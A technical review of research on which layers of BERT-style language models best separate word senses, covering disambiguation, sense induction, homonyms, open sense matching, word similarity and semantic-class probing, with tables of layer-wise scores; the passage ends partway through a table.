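They first checked whether WordNet divides words into more senses than ODE does. After filtering, the words in both sets had almost the same number of senses, averaging 2.82 in SemCor and 2.93 in ODE, so they concluded that granularity was not the cause. But this rules out only a difference in the number of senses. WordNet's senses could still be closer in meaning than ODE's, and WordNet has a reputation for close senses.

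Ordinary text contains many examples of a common sense and few of a rare one, so they then tested whether this imbalance lowers scores on SemCor. With exactly five examples for every sense, DeBERTa-v3's best layer scored 88.07 on ODE and 70.86 on SemCor, so most of the gap remained. The best SemCor score barely changed, which also shows that five examples are enough for a usable centroid.

The remaining explanation was the examples themselves. Teglia and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity between uses of a word in the same sense and between uses in different senses. In layer 7 of DeBERTa-v3, the average on SemCor was 0.61 for the same sense and 0.48 for different senses. On ODE, the averages were 0.69 and 0.18. They took this to mean that ODE's dictionary examples of one sense resemble each other and differ clearly from examples of the word's other senses.

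The ODE similarities are hard to believe, and there may well be an error in their calculation. At layer 1 a word's vector is still close to its input embedding, which is the same for every sense, so uses of different senses should be almost as similar as uses of one sense. On SemCor the similarities are 0.80 for different senses and 0.83 for the same sense, but on ODE they are 0.26 and 0.83. A gap that wide should make the senses very easy to tell apart, yet the ODE score at layer 1 is only 72.8. Of the twelve layers, layers 1, 2 and 12 have the widest gaps and the lowest scores.

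The explanation is plausible even without those numbers. Lexicographers choose or trim example sentences to illustrate one sense clearly, whereas the SemCor texts were written for other purposes. A score of 90 on ODE therefore reflects performance on clear contexts more than on ordinary text. The SemCor similarities are believable, and they show the problem at the top of DeBERTa-v3. At layer 12 they are 0.82 within a sense and 0.79 between senses, almost the same as at layer 1.

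### Earlier results for BERT

Loureiro, Rezaee and colleagues (2021) found in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* that the upper layers of BERT-base and BERT-large separate word senses clearly better than the lower layers. They built sense centroids from SemCor for each layer and tested them on a different collection of texts, keeping only sentences whose labelled senses all occurred in SemCor. This left 14,645 of 113,518 labelled words, but ensured that every test word had a centroid for its correct sense. The paper shows the individual layer scores only as a graph.

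Researchers at the time usually added up the vectors of the last four layers, which are layers 9 to 12 in BERT-base. Loureiro and colleagues judged this "sensible, even if not optimal". The 2025 figures support that judgement, since layers 9 to 11 are at or near the peak and layer 12 is not far below.

With this sum, the nearest-centroid method scored 72.2 for BERT-base and 73.5 for BERT-large on a standard benchmark of 7,253 test words. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense in SemCor, regardless of the sentence, scored 64.8. Layer 1 scored between 42 and 50 in the tests by Teglia and colleagues, which suggests that it does worse than this baseline, although the test words were different.

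Some of the remaining errors reflect how finely WordNet, the benchmark's dictionary, divides word senses. BERT-large scored 75.1 on nouns but 63.2 on verbs, and WordNet lists 41 senses for the verb "run", twelve of which involve motion. Trained annotators agree on only 64% to 80% of words in three of the benchmark's datasets. When Loureiro and colleagues merged senses from the same subject area, BERT-large's score rose to 82.8, though the score for always guessing the most common sense also rose, to 76.2.

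### Finding senses without labels

Unlike nearest-centroid disambiguation, which needs labelled examples and a list of senses, word sense induction uses neither. The researcher gathers many occurrences of a word and groups their vectors into clusters, hoping that each cluster corresponds to one sense. This is a stricter test of a layer because the senses have to be distinct enough to separate without labels.

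Abdine, Kamal Eddine and colleagues (2022), in *Word Sense Induction with Hierarchical Clustering and Mutual Information Maximization*, tried every layer of several larger models on two sets of test words from research competitions held in 2010 and 2013. They started with each occurrence as its own cluster and kept merging the most similar clusters until seven remained. For their main experiments they used the layers that work best for judging machine translations, because induction is supposed to work without labelled data for choosing a layer. They then checked which layers would have been best. These are the results on the 2010 words, where the score combines two measures of how well the clusters match the labelled senses:

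| Model | Layer chosen in advance | Score | Best layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (24 layers) | 18 | 51.14 | 21 | 52.17 |
| RoBERTa-large (24 layers) | 17 | 51.71 | 10 | 54.50 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge (48 layers) | 40 | 51.95 | 32 | 58.35 |

On the 2013 words, the best layers were 20, 9 and 33, each only one layer away from the best layer on the other set.

The paper's main contribution was a small network that refined the vectors of each word before clustering. It raised RoBERTa-large from 51.71 to 55.10 and did nothing for the other two models. Using layer 32 of DeBERTa-xlarge without any refinement scored higher than every refined model. (This was the original DeBERTa, not the v3 version, and Abdine and colleagues used a copy fine-tuned on an inference task, which may have made its top layers less suitable for word senses.)

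These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (*In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, 2026) criticise Abdine and colleagues, among others, for comparing settings on the same data they used for the final scores. They also object that competition organisers prefer test words with several senses. Many words in ordinary text have only one sense, and an induction method has to recognise those too.

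Mosolova and colleagues drew a sample from SemCor that kept the natural mix of words, and clustered the vectors from each model's best layer. BERT-large scored 71.1, below the 73.6 of a baseline that assumes no word is ambiguous and puts all occurrences of each word into a single cluster. It matched the baseline only on verbs, at 65.8 against 65.7. Adding up to 150 unlabelled sentences per word raised BERT-large's overall score to the baseline's level on the development data, but on the test data it scored slightly lower, at 74.0 against 74.4. Only systems that used the online dictionary Wiktionary beat the baseline. GPT-4o scored 66.9 when prompted to sort the sentences directly.

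A well-chosen layer gives better clusters, but even the best layer of BERT-large isn't enough on its own to determine how many senses a word has. The high scores on SemCor and ODE depend on someone having supplied the list of senses and some examples of each.

### Unrelated meanings

Many WordNet senses are close variants of one meaning. Homonyms, such as the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that holds money, have unrelated meanings, so the correct sense is less open to dispute. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied homonyms in 21 models in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*. Language models wrote twenty sentences for each homonym, ten per meaning, and linguists checked the sentences.

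Ma and colleagues measured how far apart the two meanings lie in degrees. They converted the cosine similarity of two vectors into an angular similarity:

AngSim = 90 − arccos(cosine similarity) × 180/π

This is 90 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They averaged it over pairs of sentences with the same meaning and over pairs with different meanings, and subtracted from each average the corresponding value for random words, which corrects for anisotropy. The disambiguation score is the difference between the two results:

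D = AngSim(same meaning) − AngSim(different meanings)

A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 36.9 degrees, and 0.6 corresponds to 53.1 degrees. If uses with the same meaning had a similarity of 0.8, uses with different meanings had 0.6, and the random-word values were equal, D would be 53.1 − 36.9 = 16.2 degrees. BERT-base-uncased reached 18.5 degrees at its best layer, and DeBERTa-v3-base reached 24.4.

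For English, the best layer was 7 in BERT-base-uncased, 11 in RoBERTa-base and 5 in DeBERTa-v3-base, compared with 10, 10 and 8 on SemCor. One possible reason for the earlier peaks in BERT and DeBERTa-v3 is that unrelated meanings need less context to separate than closely related ones. The measures also differ. D increases with the average angle between the meanings, while the nearest-centroid score counts how often the right centroid is closest, so a layer with a smaller angle but less scatter can score higher on the second measure.

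The best layers differ more between the larger models. For homonyms, the best layer was 21 in RoBERTa-large and 15 in BERT-large. For sense induction, the best layers were 9 and 10 in RoBERTa-large and 20 and 21 in BERT-large. Which model has the later best layer therefore depends on the test, and no rule such as "use the layer at 80% of the depth" fits both models.

The best layer also depends on the language. Multilingual DeBERTa-v3 was best at layer 6 of 12 for English homonyms and at layer 11 for Chinese. In nearly every model, a homonym's two meanings were further apart in English than in Chinese, which Ma and colleagues link mainly to the smaller share of Chinese text in most models' training data.

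Grammar accounts for part of the separation. Half of the homonyms had meanings that belong to different parts of speech, such as "fly" the insect and "fly" the action. These meanings were further apart than those that share a part of speech, and in English the difference was usually clearest in an earlier layer than the one with the highest D. A lower layer may therefore appear to separate the meanings of "fly" when it mostly separates nouns from verbs. The SemCor and ODE tests avoid this problem because all candidates there share a part of speech.

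Models that read from left to right show no common pattern. In the homonym study, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did best at layer 6 of 32. When Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes for the 1,000 most frequent senses in SemCor, the scores of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model fell in the middle layers and partly recovered later. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied three left-to-right models in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. By contrast, they found that the vectors for an ambiguous word differed most in the middle layers and grew more alike towards the end, while the models' predictions for the next word grew further apart.

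Scott and colleagues conclude that late layers still encode sense distinctions, but in a form that cosine similarity doesn't detect. This possibility is important for any model, but their sentences are a poor test of it. One of their pairs is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". When a left-to-right model reaches "bank", it has processed the same words in both sentences, so its two vectors for "bank" are identical at every layer and can't encode different senses.

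### Where the word stands and how long the sentence is

In a BERT-style model, the clue to a word's sense can come before or after the word, but its distance from the word may still matter. Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024) studied this in BERT-base-uncased in *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*. They took vectors from three points inside each layer: after self-attention, in the middle of the feed-forward network, and at the output, which is the layer vector used in the rest of this report.

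The first dataset had short sentences of a fixed form, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", with the target word always the second word. Linear probes identified the sense best in the middle and upper layers, consistent with the other studies. The second dataset had longer sentences from news articles and Wikipedia, with the target word in any position, and the probes scored about the same at every layer. They failed almost completely on a reduced version of this dataset with one sentence per sense.

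Vijayakumar and colleagues warn that findings about where BERT encodes senses don't carry over from one word position or sentence length to another. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. If each sense has only one sentence, the senses in the test set never appear in the training set, so no probe could learn them from any vector. In the full dataset, the number of examples per sense was very uneven, which Vijayakumar and colleagues suggest as a reason for the flat scores. The two datasets also differ in topic and style, not only in word position and sentence length.

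Their similarity measurements don't depend on a probe. In the short sentences, the vectors for two senses of a word moved apart mainly in the upper layers. In the longer ones, some differences already appeared in the lower layers. The word's position or its neighbours could cause these lower-layer differences even if its sense stayed the same. Testing this would require moving the same target word and the same clue around within otherwise similar sentences.

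### How far the word form outweighs the sense

In all of these tests the candidates are uses of the same word, so the shared word form cancels out. It doesn't disappear from the vectors, however. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much it contributes compared with meaning, using 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor. They computed the average similarity M for four kinds of sentence pair: the same word in the same sense, the same word in different senses, two synonyms with the same meaning, and two unrelated words. From these they calculated a ratio:

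R = (M[same word, different sense] − M[synonyms]) / (M[same word, same sense] − M[unrelated words])

For example, similarities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, in the order of the formula, would give an R of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. A positive R means that sharing a word form makes two uses more alike than sharing a meaning does. An R of zero means that sharing a form and sharing a meaning have the same effect.

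R was positive at every layer of all nine models in the study, from BERT-base to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. In BERT-base it fell from 0.66 at layer 1 to 0.23 at layer 10, rose to 0.36 at layer 11 and dropped to 0.21 at layer 12. In ELECTRA it fell to its minimum of 0.25 at layer 7 and then rose to 0.54 at layer 12. Ait Hou and Hwa number the layers from 0, so the layer numbers here are one higher than theirs. The caption of their table puts BERT-base's minimum at layer 10, but the table itself has a lower value, 0.209, at layer 12, so the caption appears to be wrong.

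These figures describe the 3,072 numbers inside each layer's feed-forward network, not the layer vectors, so they can't be compared directly with the SemCor scores. They fit the finding that BERT's last layer still separates senses well, but fit less well with the idea that BERT's top layers rebuild the identity of the input word. That should have raised R at the end, as happened in ELECTRA.

The influence of the word form seems concentrated in a few directions. In GPT-2, Ait Hou and Hwa identified the directions in which words differ most from their synonyms. Removing 20 of them lowered the average R from 0.65 to 0.41, and removing 50 made it negative, so that synonyms became more alike than different senses of one word. They had chosen the directions using synonym pairs, so some improvement on such pairs is unsurprising. Without this kind of correction, the river "bank" will on average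 be more similar to the financial "bank" than to "shore", even in BERT's last layer.

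## Comparing different words and searching the whole vocabulary

Disambiguation compares only the senses of one word, such as "bank", so whatever the word itself contributes to its vectors affects every candidate equally. When the candidates belong to different words, that contribution can determine which one is chosen, and a lower layer usually works best. In BERT-large, the best layer drops from 23 to 11.

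### When the right word isn't given

Open sense matching assigns each use of a word the nearest sense in the whole inventory, not just the nearest of that word's own senses. For example, WordNet puts the sense of "run" in "She will run in the 400 metres" in the same synset as a sense of "race", with the gloss "compete in a race". Disambiguation considers only the senses of "run", including others such as managing a company, while open sense matching also considers the "race" sense. Choosing the "race" sense counts as an error, even though it means the same thing.

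A simple model shows what this does to the choice of layer. Suppose a vector v is the sum of a part w that depends only on the word form and a part m that depends only on the meaning:

v = √f · w + √(1 − f) · m

Here w and m have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and so are the parts for different forms and for different meanings. The number f is the share of the vector's squared length that comes from the word form. Two uses that share only their form then have a cosine similarity of f, and two that share only their meaning have 1 − f. The margin is how far the right sense, with a similarity of 1, lies ahead of its closest rival:

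| f | "run", manage | "race", compete | Margin in disambiguation | Margin in open matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Disambiguation gets steadily easier as word form has less influence on the vectors, but open matching gets easier only until synonyms become hard to tell apart. Real vectors for the same sense also vary, and with thousands of candidates instead of a handful, a wrong one may come close by chance. So open matching should work best at a layer where context has already separated the senses but word form still has a strong influence.

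*LMMS Reloaded* adds that open matching, which searches the whole vocabulary, needs a layer that places different words sensibly relative to each other. A layer that puts "eat" closer to "sleep" than to "drink" does no harm in disambiguation, because disambiguation only compares senses of the same word.

### Fourteen models on two tasks

Loureiro and colleagues used the same vectors for both tasks and changed only the list of candidates. At each layer, they built centroids from SemCor for 33,362 senses, about 16% of those in WordNet. They then classified the same 14,645 labelled words as in their earlier tests of BERT.

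The 14 models are six versions of BERT, two each of RoBERTa and XLNet, and four of ALBERT. Two of the BERT versions learned by masking whole words rather than individual pieces of words. XLNet is a 2019 model trained to predict words in a shuffled order, and ALBERT is a compact relative of BERT that reuses one set of weights at every layer. The table gives each model's best layer, with its F1 score in brackets. The last column gives the open matching score for the usual sum of the last four layers.

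| Model | Layers | Best for disambiguation | Best for open matching | Open matching, last four summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base cased | 12 | 11 (72.5) | 7 (61.2) | 59.2 |
| BERT-base uncased | 12 | 11 (73.0) | 5 (63.1) | 58.6 |
| BERT-large cased | 24 | 23 (74.7) | 11 (63.8) | 57.7 |
| BERT-large uncased | 24 | 23 (72.9) | 11 (64.3) | 56.8 |
| BERT-large cased, whole-word | 24 | 23 (73.0) | 11 (62.1) | 59.7 |
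| BERT-large uncased, whole-word | 24 | 17 (72.7) | 11 (64.8) | 59.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 10 (72.9) | 4 (64.2) | 61.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 15 (74.9) | 8 (65.3) | 64.1 |
| XLNet-base | 12 | 10 (70.9) | 4 (61.2) | 34.7 |
| XLNet-large | 24 | 8 (72.7) | 7 (63.6) | 28.0 |
| ALBERT-base | 12 | 8 (68.9) | 5 (61.8) | 60.0 |
| ALBERT-large | 24 | 10 (70.5) | 9 (64.1) | 60.0 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 24 | 12 (71.4) | 7 (64.5) | 54.9 |
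| ALBERT-xxlarge | 12 | 7 (73.8) | 4 (65.8) | 65.8 |

In every model, the best layer for open matching was lower than the best layer for disambiguation. The difference ranged from one layer in XLNet-large and ALBERT-large to twelve in three of the BERT-large models. The last layer was never the best for either task, and layer 0 was the worst for both.

The exact position of the best layer is uncertain in some cases. With 14,645 test words, a score near 73 has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and RoBERTa-large scores 74 or 75 on disambiguation at every layer from 10 to 21. Its best layer, 15, could easily have been 12 or 18. BERT-large climbs more slowly and reaches 75 only at layers 22 and 23, so the gap between its best layers for the two tasks is more convincing.

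A poor choice of layer also lowers scores more in open matching than in disambiguation. In BERT-large, the sum of the last four layers scores 0.9 points below the best single layer on disambiguation and 6.1 points below it on open matching. In XLNet-large, the same sum gets less than half the best single layer's score on open matching.

ALBERT's layers all share the same weights, so no layer can have learned its own function. Yet ALBERT-xlarge does best at layer 12 on one task and at layer 7 on the other. In that model at least, layers perform differently because of how many times the vector has been through the same computation.

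Loureiro and colleagues repeated the comparison on the standard disambiguation benchmark. The layer they had picked on the first set beat the last layer in all 14 models for open matching, but lost to it in six of them for disambiguation. RoBERTa-large's layer 15 fell from 74.9 to 66.3, while its last layer scored 71.2. The benchmark search also covers senses with no labelled examples, whose centroids they filled in from related senses, and this may have hurt some layers more than others. The evidence that open matching works better at lower layers is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact ranking of layers on disambiguation.

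Matching to synsets turned out to be harder than matching to exact word senses, even though it removes the need to choose between synonyms. The strict marking rule, which counts "race" for "run" as an error, therefore doesn't seem to cause the problem. With a weighted mix of all layers and help from WordNet's glosses, BERT-large scored 60.8 when it had to find the exact word sense and 51.0 when it had to find the synset. RoBERTa-large fell from 62.2 to 50.2. A synset's centroid can average the vectors of several words, so it may not closely resemble any of them. ARES, a rival set of BERT-large sense vectors built from extra sentences gathered for each synset, largely avoided the drop, scoring 61.4 on word senses and 60.7 on synsets.

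Even when the nearest sense was wrong, the right one was usually close. For BERT-large, it was among the five nearest senses in 86.7% of cases.

### Words without a sentence

Other comparisons, such as how similar "car" is to "automobile" in general, involve no particular sentence. The two words share no form that could help to match them, but the lower layers are still useful because they hold what the model has learned about each word across all its uses, with little added from any one context.

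Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, tested this kind of knowledge in English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish, using a separate BERT-base for each language and a multilingual one for comparison. They had five tasks:

- rating the similarity of word pairs, scored by correlation with human ratings
- solving analogies
- finding a word's translation
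- retrieving documents in another language
- classifying how two words are related, for example as synonyms or opposites

They made one static vector per word, either by feeding in the word alone or by averaging its vectors over 10 or 100 sentences.

These are some of their results for single layers, with vectors averaged over up to 100 sentences. The translation score averages over words, and each word scores 1 if its correct translation ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

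| Layer | English similarity | Finnish similarity | English analogies | English–German translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.503 | 0.445 | 0.220 | 0.310 |
| 1 | **0.513** | **0.466** | 0.272 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.510 | 0.436 | 0.285 | **0.400** |
| 4 | 0.505 | 0.430 | **0.293** | 0.394 |
| 6 | 0.459 | 0.421 | 0.240 | 0.373 |
| 9 | 0.361 | 0.346 | 0.171 | 0.272 |
| 12 | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.229 | 0.287 |

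Every single-layer peak they report lies between layers 1 and 5. The English scores recover slightly between layers 9 and 12, which would fit the idea that BERT's top layers partly rebuild the word. But the Finnish similarity scores keep falling, so this is only weak evidence.

Averaging several layers gave a starker contrast. When words were fed in alone, the average of layers 0 to 6 scored 0.561 on similarity and 0.432 on translation, while the average of layers 6 to 12 scored 0.218 and 0.230. (The paper describes the second group as the top six layers, but its detailed results suggest it was these seven.) These scores exaggerate the weakness of the upper layers, because a lone word is an unusual input for a model trained on running text. With real sentences as input, layer 12 alone scored 0.390 on English similarity.

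The upper layers can also help when averaged with lower ones. For English–German translation with 100 sentences per word, the average of layers 0 to 6 scored 0.504 and the average of all thirteen scored 0.542, although layer 12 did poorly alone. Vulić and colleagues concluded that knowledge about words is concentrated in the lower layers but spread across many. The best layer at which to stop averaging varied with the task and the language.

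On the fifth task, classifying relations between English words, the top layer did almost as well as the lower layers. For this task, Vulić and colleagues trained a neural network on the vectors instead of measuring cosine similarity. With each word fed in alone, the average of layers 0 to 2 scored 0.688 and layer 12 scored 0.683. On English–German translation, the same two sets of vectors scored 0.390 and 0.104. So the top layer still holds information about how words are related, and a trained network can extract it, but how close its vectors are to each other does not reflect that information.

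*Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings* (Bommasani, Davis and Cardie, 2020) also reduced contextual vectors to one per word, and compared the results with human ratings on four sets of English word pairs. Averaging over sentences clearly beat giving the model the word alone. With 100,000 sentences in total, or about 50 for each of the 2,005 words, layers 0 to 3 of BERT-base did best.

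The best layer moved up as they added sentences. On the SimLex-999 pairs, BERT-large did best at layer 1 with 100,000 sentences, at layer 6 with 500,000 and at layer 15 with a million. A little statistics accounts for this. If a word's vectors at some layer scatter around their mean with variance σ², the average of n independent ones has a variance of

σ² / n

An upper layer might have a better mean but a larger σ², because context changes its vectors more. The scatter hides this advantage when there are few sentences, but averages out as more are added. Still, the best score on SimLex-999 rose only from 0.504 to 0.524, which is within the margin of error for 999 pairs. The move from layer 1 to layer 15 is therefore stronger evidence that the layers perform similarly than that layer 15 is especially good.

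Bommasani and colleagues found similar patterns in other models. RoBERTa-base did best on all four sets at the layer they number 0. If their layer 0 is the first transformer block and not the input embedding, each of their layers is numbered one higher in this report.

Studies differ on how much averaging across sentences helps. Vulić and colleagues found that 100 sentences per word were only marginally better than 10, and that on some tasks feeding in the word alone worked almost as well. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) also reports that the gains from more text level off quickly, but describes the results for lone words as dismal. The choice of layers may explain part of the disagreement, since Vulić and colleagues averaged several lower layers while Bommasani and colleagues used one layer at a time. Averaging across sentences also takes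 a lot of compute because the model has to process every sentence. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) examines short prompts as a less compute-intensive way to get word vectors from text embedding models.

### Similarity and relatedness

Averaging a word's vectors over sentences blends its senses, which is a problem when a comparison involves only one of them. A bishop is like a rook because both are chess pieces, and like a rabbi because both are clergy. Chronis and Erk (2020), in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*, use this example to argue that even comparing two isolated words depends on context, because each word is the context for the other.

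They collected up to 100 sentences per word from the British National Corpus and took the word's vectors from BERT-base. At each layer they then sorted these into as many as ten clusters. The centroids a₁, a₂ and so on stand for the main uses of one word, and b₁, b₂ and so on for those of the other. The similarity of the two words is that of their closest pair of uses:

MaxSim = maxⱼ,ₖ cos(aⱼ, bₖ)

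If one cluster for "bishop" holds its chess uses and another its church uses, the chess cluster should lie closest to "rook" and the church cluster closest to "rabbi". A single average would mix the two senses, and both comparisons would have to use that same vector.

Chronis and Erk also separated similarity from relatedness. "Rug" and "carpet" are similar, since one can replace the other in "The bug is on the rug". "Car" and "gasoline" are related, since they often occur together, but nobody fills a gasoline with car. The two kinds of rating gave different best layers, which are converted here from a count that starts at 0 for the first transformer block:

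| Word pairs | Kind of rating | Best layer | Clusters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | similarity | 9 | 5 | 0.608 |
| SimVerb-3500 | similarity | 8 | 7 | 0.531 |
| WordSim-353, similarity part | similarity | 10 | 8 | 0.826 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness part | relatedness | 12 | 7 | 0.665 |
| MEN | relatedness | 12 | 9 | 0.793 |
| YP-130 | relatedness | 12 | 9 | 0.715 |

The last layer of BERT-base did best on every relatedness set, including the full WordSim-353, which Chronis and Erk classed as a relatedness set. A plausible reason is that "car" appears among the same words as "gasoline" when the text is about refuelling, and by layer 12 attention has brought much of that shared context into both vectors.

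The results also weaken the rule that lower layers are best for comparing words. With one average per word, Bommasani and colleagues' best BERT-base score on SimLex-999 was 0.513, at layer 3. With clusters, the best score was 0.608, at layer 9. The sentences came from different sources, so clustering may not account for the whole gain. But on the MEN pairs, clustering itself raised scores at layer 9 and above, lowered them at layers 3 to 8, and made little difference at layers 1 and 2. The upper layers evidently hold information that helps to compare words, and a single average loses some of it.

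Chronis and Erk chose the best layer and number of clusters using the same ratings they report, which inflates the scores a little. As a check, they pooled all the centroids from runs with one to nine clusters to avoid choosing a number. At layer 8, the pooled centroids still scored 0.605 on SimLex-999. The exact peak layer for similarity is less certain, because layer 12 came within 0.001 of layer 10 on the similarity part of WordSim-353.

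The clusters don't always correspond to dictionary senses. Human raters scored the similarity of "cat" and "lion" at 6.75 out of 10. The predicted score was 5.79 with one average per word and 6.33 with seven clusters. The closest pair was a "cat" cluster with no obvious theme, which often contrasted cats with other species, and a "lion" cluster in which lions were tamed or lay down like lambs. There were also clusters for pet cats and wild lions, but neither was in the closest pair.

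### If word form helps, why does layer 0 do badly?

Loureiro and colleagues suggest that open sense matching peaks at a lower layer because the lower layers hold information about words. Layer 0 has the most direct access to that information but scores worst, which at first seems to contradict their explanation.

It isn't, and the reason is a matter of logic. If the right sense is the nearest of all 33,362, it is also the nearest among the senses of its own word. Every correct answer in open matching is therefore a correct answer in disambiguation at the same layer, and the two scores are linked:

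open matching score = disambiguation score × share of those answers that no other word's sense beats

Layer 0 of BERT-large scores 53 on disambiguation, probably with help from words that have only one candidate sense. Its open matching score can't be higher than that, even if it never confuses two words. The same calculation for the upper layers shows what they gain and lose:

| BERT-large | Disambiguation | Open matching | Share that survives the open search |
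|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 53 | at most 53 | not known |
| Layer 11 | 71 | 63.8 | 90% |
| Layers 21 to 24, summed | 73.8 | 57.7 | 78% |

Layer 11 performs best because it is only slightly worse than the top layer at choosing between a word's senses and much better at excluding other words.

If this account is right, layer 0 should do well on any task that doesn't require choosing between a word's senses. Word similarity is such a task when each word has a single vector. Vulić and colleagues found that layer 0 scored 0.503 on English similarity, against 0.513 for the best layer. Layer 0 did less well on analogies and translation, so a few layers of processing can help even when the task doesn't require choosing a sense.

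Fading word form may not be the whole cause. On the standard benchmark, the last layer of XLNet-large scored 66.2 on disambiguation but only 27.9 on open matching, so fewer than half of its correct choices remained correct when it searched the whole vocabulary. For the last layer of RoBERTa-large, about 79% did. Anisotropy or another irregularity in how the vectors are arranged could contribute to such differences. Counting the types of wrong answers at each layer would help to identify the cause. If it is fading word form, most of the senses ranked above the right one should belong to synonyms or words close in meaning, such as "race" for "run". If unrelated words rank above it just as often, the cause is something else.

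## Reading broad categories of meaning, or supersenses, from each layer

Open sense matching had 33,362 candidates for every word. WordNet's supersenses reduce them to 45 broad categories, so a probe only has to place "trout" in noun.animal or "sword" in noun.artifact. On a similar set of broad classes, the usefulness of BERT-base's vectors rises until about layer 10 and then levels off, so the last layer does about as well as any. But when a word nearly always belongs to one category, a much lower layer can do as well or better.

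### What a probe can get from the word alone

Supersenses are a useful test because different words can share one. "Trout", "mouse" and "horse" can all be noun.animal, so a probe has to find something that their vectors have in common.

The drawback is that a word's supersense often doesn't depend on the sentence it appears in. Levine and colleagues give "sword" as an example of a word with only one supersense. A probe that recognises "sword" can label it correctly every time without using the context.

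A probe on a higher layer can make much better use of context and still score lower than one that memorises each word's usual category. Suppose a test has 1,000 word uses. In 800 of them the word has only one possible category. In the other 200 it has two, and the more common one is right in 150 of them. The memorising probe gets 800 + 150 = 950 right. The probe on the higher layer, where context has made the words themselves harder to recognise, gets 180 of the 200 ambiguous uses right but only 760 of the other 800, for a total of 940.

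Testing on words absent from the probe's training data rules out this kind of lookup, but not the model's own memory. If the layer 0 vectors of "trout" and "salmon" are similar, a probe trained on "salmon" may well label "trout" correctly without using the sentence. The clearest test is an ambiguous word in its less common category, such as "mouse" for the computer device, because both the lookup and the model's memory then lead to the wrong answer.

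### Names that change category

Tufa, Beinborn and Vossen (2023) ran a test of this kind in *A WordNet View on Crosslingual Contextualized Language Models*. They used names of people, places, organisations and events instead of WordNet's supersenses, because large labelled collections of names exist in many languages. Their main model was XLM-R, a twelve-layer relative of RoBERTa trained on text in many languages.

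In one experiment they trained a probe on English names that belong to a single class at least 90% of the time. They then tested it on other sentences, some with names of this kind and some with ambiguous names. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the four classes:

| XLM-R layer | Names with one usual class | Ambiguous names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| 3 | **0.94** | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 | **0.36** |
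| 9 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0.82 | **0.36** |

With the same probe and model, the last layer (layer 12) is the worst of the thirteen layers on names with one usual class but ties for the best on ambiguous names. Static embeddings scored 0.87 on the first group and 0.30 on the second.

A score of 0.36 is still poor, probably in large part because of the training data. The probe was trained only on names that were enough by themselves to determine the answer, so it could label them correctly without learning to use context.

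Another experiment trained and tested the probe on 21 ambiguous names, with three classes. Some of these names lean towards one class. "Chimera", for example, is usually an organisation but sometimes a person. These are the F1 scores for names that are mostly organisations:

| What the name refers to in the sentence | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
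| A location | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| A person | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

At layer 0 the probe can use only the name itself, so it classifies organisations well and everything else badly. By layer 3, context has corrected most of the errors, but some of them return by layer 12.

The drop at layer 12 may be specific to XLM-R. Tufa and colleagues also tested English BERT on names that lean towards different classes in English, Dutch and German. Its average score over the three classes rose from 0.48 at layer 0 to 0.79 at layer 3 and was still 0.79 at layer 12. Multilingual BERT usually did better at layer 12 than at layer 3, although Tufa and colleagues describe the pattern as the same in all three models.

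With so few names, the individual scores are rough. The paper also says a name leans towards a class if at least 95% of its uses belong to that class. None of the 21 names reaches 95% in the paper's own counts, so the rule actually used must have been looser.

### Thirty-four classes in Wikipedia

*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed results for individual layers. It uses a Wikipedia corpus in which more than 17 million words and phrases are each labelled with one of 34 classes, based on their meaning in the sentence. "Apple" is labelled as an organisation when it means the company and as food when it means the fruit. The classes overlap with WordNet's supersenses but suit an encyclopedia better. Person, location, organisation and art (which includes films) account for about 74%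 of the test items.

For each class, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no classifier, a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units, on the vectors of one layer of BERT-base-uncased. Together the 34 networks have 26.8 million weights, about a thousand times as many as linear probes would need, so they can extract categories that cosine similarity or a linear probe might miss. The training and test words were different, so the classifiers could not succeed just by memorizing each word's class.

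They scored each pairing of a word with a class, using up to 100 sentences per pairing. "Airheads", for example, is both a candy and a film. The film sense occurs in 47 sentences, and the art classifier passes if it gets at least 24 of them right. Scoring by pairing gives rare and common pairings equal weight. A score of 0.83 therefore doesn't mean that 83% of sentences were classified correctly, because a classifier that gets 24 of the 47 right receives the same credit as one that gets them all right.

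The table shows the F1 scores on the test words. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which each word had a single vector (the average over all its labelled uses) and the task was to predict every class the word can have.

| Layer | One vector per use | Gain over the layer below | One average per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 | | 0.744 |
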